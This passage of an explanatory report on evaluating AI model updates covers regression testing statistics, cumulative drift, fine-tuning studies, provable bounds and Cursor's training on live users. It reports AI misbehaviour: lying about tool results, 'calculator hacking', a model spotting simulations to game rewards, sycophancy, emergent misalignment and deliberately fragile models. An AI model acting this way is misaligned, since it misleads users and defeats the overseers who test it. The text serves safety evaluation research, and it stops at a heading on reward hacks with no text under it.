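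Related methods can sometimes identify a wholesale replacement. LLMmap, for example, uses eight questions to distinguish 42 known model versions with more than 95% accuracy, but its designers made it insensitive to small changes. Otherwise testers depend on what the provider discloses. *Silent Updates* (2026) therefore examines whether providers' public documents let outsiders work out when a system changed. B3IT found lasting changes on eight endpoints, but the researchers could directly explain only one. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January 2026 the company began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one.

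## Comparing an update with its predecessor

Before releasing an update, a developer can run the old and new versions side by side, which outside testers often can't do. The developer can then check whether the model has got worse, as well as whether it has changed. Because no finite test can prove that the new version is exactly as good as the old one, the developer can show at most that it is unlikely to be worse by more than a stated amount on a stated measure.

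### Measure and tolerance

Finding no significant difference between two versions does not show that the update did no harm. If the old version answers 450 of 500 questions correctly (90%) and the new one answers 445 of a different 500 (89%), the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 5, so the new version could be a good deal worse. A test with only 50 questions per version would be even more likely to miss a real loss.

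Medical researchers avoid this with a *non-inferiority test*. They decide in advance on the largest loss they would tolerate, called the margin, and accept the new treatment only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. A treatment tested on too few patients therefore usually fails. With a margin of 2 points, the update above would fail.

Developers have to choose the margin by judgment, because statistics can't determine it. Losing 2 points in mathematics may be acceptable in exchange for faster answers. But if a chatbot's refusal rate for dangerous requests falls from 99% to 97%, it answers three times as many of them.

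The choice is harder when there are several measures. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, ask whether an update has to improve all of them, even those already nearly perfect. Their rule accepts an update that is better on at least one measure and within the margin on the rest. This is reasonable for one update but can go wrong over a long series.

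### How many items a comparison needs

If a tester gives each version its own random sample of n items, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies of the old and new versions. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%.

| True accuracy, old and new | Fall | Items needed per version |
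|---|---|---|
| 90% and 88% | 2 points | about 3,800 |
| 90% and 89.7% | 0.3 points | about 159,000 |
| 90% and 84% | 6 points | about 490 |

Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a fall of 0.3 points takes about 40 times as many items as detecting one of 2 points. Few benchmarks are close to that size. MMLU-Pro, a large one, has 12,032 exam-style questions.

Giving both versions the same items usually reduces the number of items needed to detect a difference. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapt a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only the items that flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. For example, an update tested on 1,000 items might show 60 losses and 40 gains, lowering accuracy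 from 90% to 88%. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 60 times with a probability of only 2.8%. Someone who treated the same results as two separate samples would get about 8% and might dismiss the fall as chance.

With paired items, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / d²,

where f is the share of items that flip and d is the fall in accuracy. To detect a fall of 0.3 points, a tester needs about 87,000 items if 10% of them flip, but only about 35,000 if 4% do. A developer therefore has to estimate how many answers an update will change before it can say how large the test should be.

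Some items flip even if nobody has updated the model. Kübler and colleagues reran a small Llama model with the same weights, then ran it with different software, on one chip instead of eight, and on older chips. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results flipped, with no significant loss of accuracy. Counting flips is a poor way to judge updates that do change the model, too. In two versions that used less precise numbers, about 9% of results flipped, but one version lost no measurable accuracy and the other lost 0.8 points.

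On a larger Llama model, the test detected a loss of 0.3 points with about 20,000 items (p = 0.025). At the observed flip rate, the test would detect a true loss of that size only about two times in three.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these cuts the test nearly in half but keeps more than 85% of the flips they later saw in two compressed versions. This works well for the kind of small disturbance they studied. But a serious new fault might show up on questions that the old version always got right, so dropping all of them from a safety test seems risky.

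### Cumulative drift and the fixed reference version

A developer could make twenty updates, each of which lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, and compare each one with its immediate predecessor on 3,800 new items per version. Each comparison would have only about a 6% chance of detecting the drop, so on average the tests would flag about one of the twenty updates. A developer that cancelled that update would still release the others. If all twenty were released, accuracy would fall from 90% to 84%.

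This is *cumulative drift*, the total change from many updates that are each too small for anyone to notice or block. The developer can detect this drift easily if it has archived the original as a *fixed reference version* and compares every later update with it. About 490 items per version are enough to detect a fall of 6 points. With the 3,800 items it was already using, the developer would have had more than an 80% chance of detecting the decline after seven updates.

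Small changes add up like this only if they tend to go in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy by 0.3 points, the typical total change after twenty would be about 1.3 points (0.3 × √20). Drift is more likely if something keeps pushing updates the same way, such as a reward for shorter answers or pressure to cut computing costs.

Researchers who study drug trials call the same problem *bio-creep*. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, the standard can slip a little every time. Feng and colleagues simulated this for diagnostic software, measuring the share of sick patients it identifies and the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could lower either measure by up to 5 points and still be acceptable. The updates alternated between the two measures, lowering one by 2.5 points and raising the other by 1.25.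 Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When updates were tested only against the last approved version, the software ended up clearly worse than the original on both measures.

Comparing updates only with the original makes the test too easy once the software has improved a lot. In another simulation, the software improved for a long time and then alternately got worse and better. This policy performed worst, because by then almost any update could pass. Feng and colleagues' preferred policies require an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period, because each test is another chance for a bad update to pass by luck. In their simulations, these policies prevented bio-creep without blocking many more of the good updates.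 However, the policies were designed for a patient population that stays the same, whereas a chatbot's users change over time.

### The cost of keeping a reference

A fixed reference version has to remain runnable. The weights are inexpensive to store, but the developer also needs the rest of the old configuration, and either suitable hardware or evidence that newer hardware doesn't affect the results.

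Saving the old model's answers is cheaper than keeping it running, but the saved answers cover only questions the tester has already asked. Saved scores are even less useful because the graders change too. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 with earlier models in 2026, it had to recalculate GPT-5's scores because it had changed its automated graders since publishing the original scores.

Tests also stop showing which of two versions is better once both get nearly everything right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a set of hacking tasks to measure how long a task models can complete by themselves. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process.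 The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its measure. To compare versions at this level, a tester needs harder tasks and a reference version that still runs.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the model has to break into. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, also called Mythos Preview, had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

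The success rate doubled, but with so few attempts this could easily be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly between two sets of ten attempts about 37% of the time (*Fisher's exact test*, p ≈ 0.37), so these counts alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. To distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with 80% power, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each checkpoint. That would be expensive, because a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The number of steps completed is probably a more efficient measure, since an attempt that fails at step 31 then counts for more than one that fails at step 5.

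Other evidence makes it likely that the newer checkpoint was stronger. It completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the newer checkpoint "much stronger". It adds that some people doubted that Mythos Preview was notably better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of the earlier checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Both sides could be right, because the name "Mythos Preview" referred to both checkpoints.

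AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release. A tester who relied on the April result to judge Mythos Preview would have underestimated the version that Anthropic's partners received.

### Replaying past conversations

Benchmarks are often a poor guide to how a model will behave with ordinary users, because benchmark questions are harder or stranger than what most people ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI present a method for comparing versions on real conversations. They take ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the candidate model write the next answer. Another model grades these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about what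 a tool returned. The rate of each kind is a forecast of how common it will be after release. Once the model is public, the researchers check the forecast by grading its real conversations in the same way.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. It needed a sample this large because misbehaviour is rare. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 answers takes about 235,000 answers from each version, by the formula for independent samples.

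The researchers compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test built from difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the existing test in 7 (54%). Three of the existing test's six failures concerned extremism. All four models had a perfect score on its extremism prompts, so the test could not predict any change, but the real rate rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

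The simulation predicted exact rates less well. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would correlate highly, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, simply repeating the rates of GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.87. By the researchers' main measure, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would not change, though it usually did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

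| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, including its tools, and say they have since corrected one likely cause.

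The method simulates only one answer, a limitation that is harder to overcome. The users in the replayed conversations were reacting to the old model. People may confide more in a warmer model and come back more often, and harm may develop only after many messages. That could be why the forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the real rate, although a poor simulation of ChatGPT might also explain it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Users may also bring new kinds of tasks to a more capable model. This mattered little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the researchers warn against assuming the same for a release that adds major new abilities.

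The method can also miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one. And like the A/B test that failed to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o, the method reveals a problem only if someone checks for it. The researchers therefore also use an automated system to search the simulated answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, this system would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared.

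Comparing an update only with its immediate predecessor can also mislead. In the published rates, harassment was only 1.1 times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2, but about twice as common as with GPT-5, whose rate was 32.0 per 100,000. Most of the increase came with GPT-5.1, and later releases never fully reversed it. Some of the increase may be due to changes in what users asked for rather than to the models.

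### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, but did not consider this especially alarming at the time.

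With GPT-5.4, both OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI found that goblins were concentrated in answers to people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of other responses. The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had used to train the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them.

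OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was given the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread. During training, mentions of the creatures without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI also found many examples that mentioned the creatures in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a feedback loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's answers, some of those answers become training data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, cites the case as an example of how training one trait can change another that seems unrelated.

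OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding assistant Codex to suppress these mentions.

The rise in goblin mentions fits the pattern of a small trait growing across releases, since OpenAI reports increases with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It is less clearly cumulative drift in the strict sense. The first increase was large enough to measure, and OpenAI noticed it but didn't act because it looked harmless. OpenAI's written account gives a percentage only for that increase and doesn't say how common the mentions were before it.

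An accuracy benchmark would not have detected the goblins, because an answer that mentions one can still be correct. A developer could save an old version's answers to a few thousand ordinary prompts and compare the frequency of every word with that in each new version's answers. With so many words, some would become much more frequent by chance, so the threshold for an alarm would have to be strict. But the check would need few resources, and the developer would not have to know beforehand which words to look for.

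## Whether a safety test still holds after the next update

An update can be small by one measure and large by another, which makes it harder for developers to save testing by reusing one version's results for the next. Distance in weights measures how far training has moved the weights. Distance in average behaviour measures how differently the model answers ordinary prompts. Distance in rare dangerous behaviour measures how differently it answers the few prompts where a bad answer could do serious harm.

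Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for something dangerous, and an update lowers the refusal rate for these prompts from 99% to 25%. The share of all prompts that get a harmful answer rises by less than 0.01 percentage points, so a test on a few thousand randomly chosen prompts would probably miss the problem.

### Harmless data and refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could unintentionally weaken its refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues measured this effect in newer open models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The training went through the examples five times in batches of 20, so it updated the weights only 25 times. They then measured the *attack success rate*, which is how often each model complied with harmful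 requests. They also tested versions that had received extra safety training before this fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Attack success rate at the start | After 100 examples, all weights trained | After 100 examples, LoRA | After 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| with 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
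| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| with 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| with 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

A test of the models with extra safety training would have found no failures, but after 25 adjustments the models complied with most requests of the same kind. LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, did much less damage at first, but the protection weakened with more data.

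Ordinary benchmarks gave a clearer warning for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a developer would have noticed that something was wrong. Qwen's fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%, and its reading comprehension score hardly changed.

Guo and colleagues argue that the training leaves the model's ability to recognise a harmful request intact but disrupts the last steps that turn recognition into refusal. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero. In one of the Llama models, making the answer start with words such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without retraining. Copying the final layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because very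 little computation happens between the final layer and the output.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics weakened safety in two small models, though less than harmful data did. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that, among harmless examples, those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to weaken safety the most.

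These experiments are a poor guide to what happens when a large provider updates its chatbot, because the models are small and the fine-tuning data contained no safety examples. OpenAI, by contrast, includes safety among the reward signals when it trains ChatGPT. The figures apply more directly to a company that fine-tunes an open model for its own use and relies on the original developer's safety tests.

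### How later training undoes a repair

When a model trains on something new, it can lose something it learned earlier, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats weakened refusals as an example of this and tries remedies from research on models that learn several tasks one after another.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on three harmless tasks in a row (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions). They used LoRA with 5,000 examples per task and tried all six possible orders. On average, the attack success rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% in Mistral 7B, from 5.8% to 33.5% in Llama 3 8B, and from 2.1% to 8.5% in Gemma 2 9B.

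Training Llama on code first raised its attack success rate by about 25 percentage points, but training it on the same code last lowered the rate by 2.5 points in one sequence and 14.2 in another. A developer therefore can't test an update once and assume it will have the same effect on a later version of the model.

The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes old material into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples that paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. In one version, they trained the model to write these responses, and in another, to match the original model's scores for each possible next token. The table gives the results for Mistral, averaged over several task orders.

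| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 9.8 |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 54.1 |
| Replay of written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 53.2 |
| Replay of the original model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 53.9 |
| Both kinds of replay | 7.1% | 60.5% | 53.6 |

Replaying written answers made Mistral much safer than the original, but it then refused two thirds of harmless requests that merely looked suspicious. Matching the original model's scores mostly preserved its behaviour, including, for Mistral, answering nearly half of the harmful requests. The four trained versions have almost the same code score, so a developer who checked only that score couldn't have told the safest version from the most dangerous.

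### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on harmless data mainly makes models comply with requests they should refuse, but some kinds of bad data make them misbehave even when nobody asks for anything harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

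The best-known figure from that work, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions that the researchers had picked after seeing interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point this out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and report a much larger replication. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs.

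Schreiber and Goldstein also tested intermediate checkpoints. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the coding skill by step 8 of 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, published a broader comparison of eight open models and 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. For each kind, they calculated

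shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate),

which is the fraction of the remaining room for deterioration that the fine-tuning used up. If a model deceives in 60% of its test answers before the fine-tuning and 80% after it, the shift is 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. Qwen3.8 may have escaped because its unusual design left LoRA with fewer places to act, so its result doesn't show that other training would be harmless.

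The comparison also shows how much a short test can miss. After training on insecure code, the models' average misalignment rate on the eight standard questions was zero, but discrimination had shifted by 0.18. After training on one set of bad mathematics data, the rate was also zero, but deception had shifted by 0.31. These models all have 70 billion weights or fewer, so the zero for insecure code agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's failure to find consistent misalignment in smaller models. The broader test suggests that some of those smaller models may have changed in ways the usual questions don't measure.

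A fix can leave similar gaps. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three fixes that made misaligned answers less common but left some that appeared only in particular contexts. Some of the prompts that triggered these remaining answers were harmless.

### Two models that no question can tell apart

Asking more questions would catch some of these problems, but even unlimited questioning of the old version could not guarantee that the next one will be safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for *black-box* tests, in which the tester sees only the model's answers.

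They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question x and an unacceptable answer y. A model f with weights θ is aligned if it never gives the answer y to the question x for any pair in O. An update is a single step of training on a dataset V:

new θ = θ − α∇L(θ; V).

Here L is the model's error on V, ∇L is the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest, and α is the step size. The model is *robust* if it still avoids every forbidden pair after the update, whatever the value of α.

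The theorem states that an aligned model need not be robust, and that no black-box test can certify that a model is. This is because two models can give the same answer to every possible question and still respond differently to the same training. The theorem applies to any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions.

A model with only two weights is enough to show how this happens:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x.

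In a balanced model, both weights are 1. In a lopsided one, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. The product is 1 in both cases, so both models return whatever number they receive. Because their answers are the same, their errors on a training example are also the same. Let g be the error multiplied by the input and the step size. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to the other:

new w₁ = w₁ − g·w₂
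new w₂ = w₂ − g·w₁.

Multiplying these gives

new product = w₁w₂ − g(w₁² + w₂²) + g²w₁w₂.

When g is small, the last term is negligible, so the product falls by about 2g in the balanced model and 100g in the lopsided one.

| With g = 0.001 | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Product before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after | 0.999 and 0.999 | 9.9999 and 0.09 |
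| Product after | 0.998 | 0.900 |

Suppose a safety rule requires f(1) to stay above 0.95. Both models pass before the update, but only the balanced one passes afterwards. In this example, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. The two models start about 9 units apart and behave identically. The update then moves the lopsided model only 0.01 units, which is enough to break the rule.

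The proof applies the same change to whole layers of a network. It multiplies one layer by a matrix A and the next by the inverse of A. The two cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same, but training affects it differently. For a suitable A, one training step on V makes the model give a forbidden answer. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

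Their definition of robustness is very demanding, because a large enough step can ruin almost any model. An ordinary Mistral 7B stopped working properly after one step at the largest size they tried. But the two-weight example shows that the problem doesn't depend on large steps.

The researchers also deliberately built fragile versions of two language models. They trained each model for one step on 32 harmless examples and measured how often it responded safely to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

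| Safe answers | Before | After a step on Alpaca | After a step on Dolly, another set of instructions | After a step on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. The result shows that such models are possible, but not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces them, and their ordinary models changed little after one step. The fragile language models also did not exactly match the ordinary ones, so a thorough enough test might have revealed a difference.

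The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on the old version's answers, which is a particular problem for systems that update their own weights in use. Evaluators can still test the new version once it exists. Those with access to the weights can also apply the planned update to a copy and test that, or look for warning signs inside the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

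### Updates with a guarantee

Access to the weights also makes it possible to guarantee something about an update before anyone has chosen the training data. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this by finding a region T around the current weights in which every possible model meets a requirement:

for every θ′ in T, the average of φ(θ′, x, y) is at most δ.

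The function φ assigns a penalty, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ is the highest average penalty the developer will accept. The developer can then train on any data with any method. If the new weights fall outside T, the software moves them back to the nearest point inside T.

In its simplest form, T is a box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The software calculates the worst outputs that any combination of weights in the box could produce, and searches for a large box that still meets the requirement. In the two-weight example, suppose each weight may move by up to 0.1. The balanced model's product then stays between 0.81 and 1.21, but the lopsided model's can range from 0 to 2.02. The lopsided model would need a much smaller box for the same guarantee, so this method can distinguish two models that give the same answer to every question.

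So far the researchers have certified only small networks or small parts of larger ones:

- a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one dense layer;
- the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier;
- a single layer that classifies hate speech or sentiment using the fixed outputs of a language model.

They haven't certified updates to a whole language model. The calculation takes little compute, at most about four times as much as running the network once. But the worst-case estimate becomes more pessimistic as networks get deeper and wider, and the box of allowed weights can become so narrow that the early layers effectively can't change.

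A narrow box also limits what the model can learn. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights to leave free. Choosing the weights this way requires some idea of what the next update will be for.

The guarantee also requires that the penalty have fixed limits and that the test examples be independent samples, kept out of training, from the population the guarantee is meant to cover. The developer has to allow for chance in the sample. For accuracy measured on N examples, the allowance at 95% confidence is √(ln 20 / (2N)), or about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples. To guarantee 90% accuracy with a sample of that size, the worst model in the box would have to score at least 93.9%.

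Even then, the guarantee applies only to average behaviour. If it allows errors on 1% of prompts and only one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a certified model could answer every dangerous prompt. A developer could certify refusals separately on a collection of dangerous requests. That guarantee would cover only requests drawn from the same population as the collection, and people who invent new jailbreaks are trying to find requests outside it.

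## Training a deployed model on its own users

Repeating a safety test after every update is much harder when the updates come every few hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has updated two of its models at about that pace. It serves a version to users, trains it on their reactions, then serves the result. This is *online training*, and Cursor's published accounts are the clearest documentation of it. The company calls it "online RL" or "real-time RL" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). "Online" is ambiguous because researchers also use it when a model learns from its own attempts at simulated tasks, without users.

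### Tab, the code-completion model

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. By September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had a large record of which suggestions people accept.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turns this record into a reward. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

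0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model trained to maximise this reward will show nothing when a suggestion would probably fail. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Training uses a *policy gradient*. The model chooses its suggestions partly at random, and each update makes those that earned a high reward more probable and those that earned a low one less probable. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward, the weights should move in the direction

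average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s).

The average has to be over suggestions made by the model being trained, which are called *on-policy* data. After a single update, the data Cursor has already collected come from a slightly different model. In an extreme case, the old version might have made suggestion A 90 times in 100 and suggestion B 10 times, while the new version makes each half the time. The old data would then underrepresent B.

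Cursor therefore has to deploy each new checkpoint to get data for the next step. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. Halving the time would double the number of steps, so a company that trains this way has a strong reason to deploy faster.

The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the suggestions Tab stopped showing were mostly ones that users would have rejected.

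### The Composer loop

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads and edits files, runs commands and can work through a task in many steps. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its training loop in March 2026:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
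3. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards.
4. The training software calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of regression tests.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it and the loop starts again.

The whole loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can release four or five checkpoints a day. If an outside evaluator needed a week to test one, Cursor could release more than 30 others in that time.

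On-policy data matters for Composer too. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are noisy, so each step needs a lot of data. Training on data from older checkpoints would also make it easier to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

Most of Composer's training still happens in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company took an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on code and then had it practise on simulated coding sessions. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, explains that a simulation can give the model 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them. A real request provides only one attempt, and if it goes badly, a paying user gets the result. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, adds that people won't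 use a poor model and so won't provide the feedback to improve it, which means online training can only refine a model that is already good.

The advantage of training a deployed model on its own users is that the users are real. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than to simulate the programmer. According to Cassano, the model can also sometimes detect that it is in a simulation, and then uses tricks to get a better reward.

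Cursor reports three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. If the changes are relative and 10% of users' replies expressed dissatisfaction before, about 9.7% would afterward. The first two measures may also overlap with the training reward. Cassano declined to describe the reward in detail, but said Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad with an answer. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o had the same weakness.

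The regression tests in step 5 are a more independent check. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from the work of Cursor's engineers. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. But Cursor keeps replacing CursorBench with harder versions, so a score from one version can't serve as a baseline for the next.

Jackson and colleagues say the tests check that a new checkpoint isn't worse than the previous one, and don't mention a fixed reference version. Small changes could add up quickly. If each of 33 checkpoints a week lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, far too little for any single comparison to detect, accuracy would fall by more than 8 points in three months.

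### Two reward hacks

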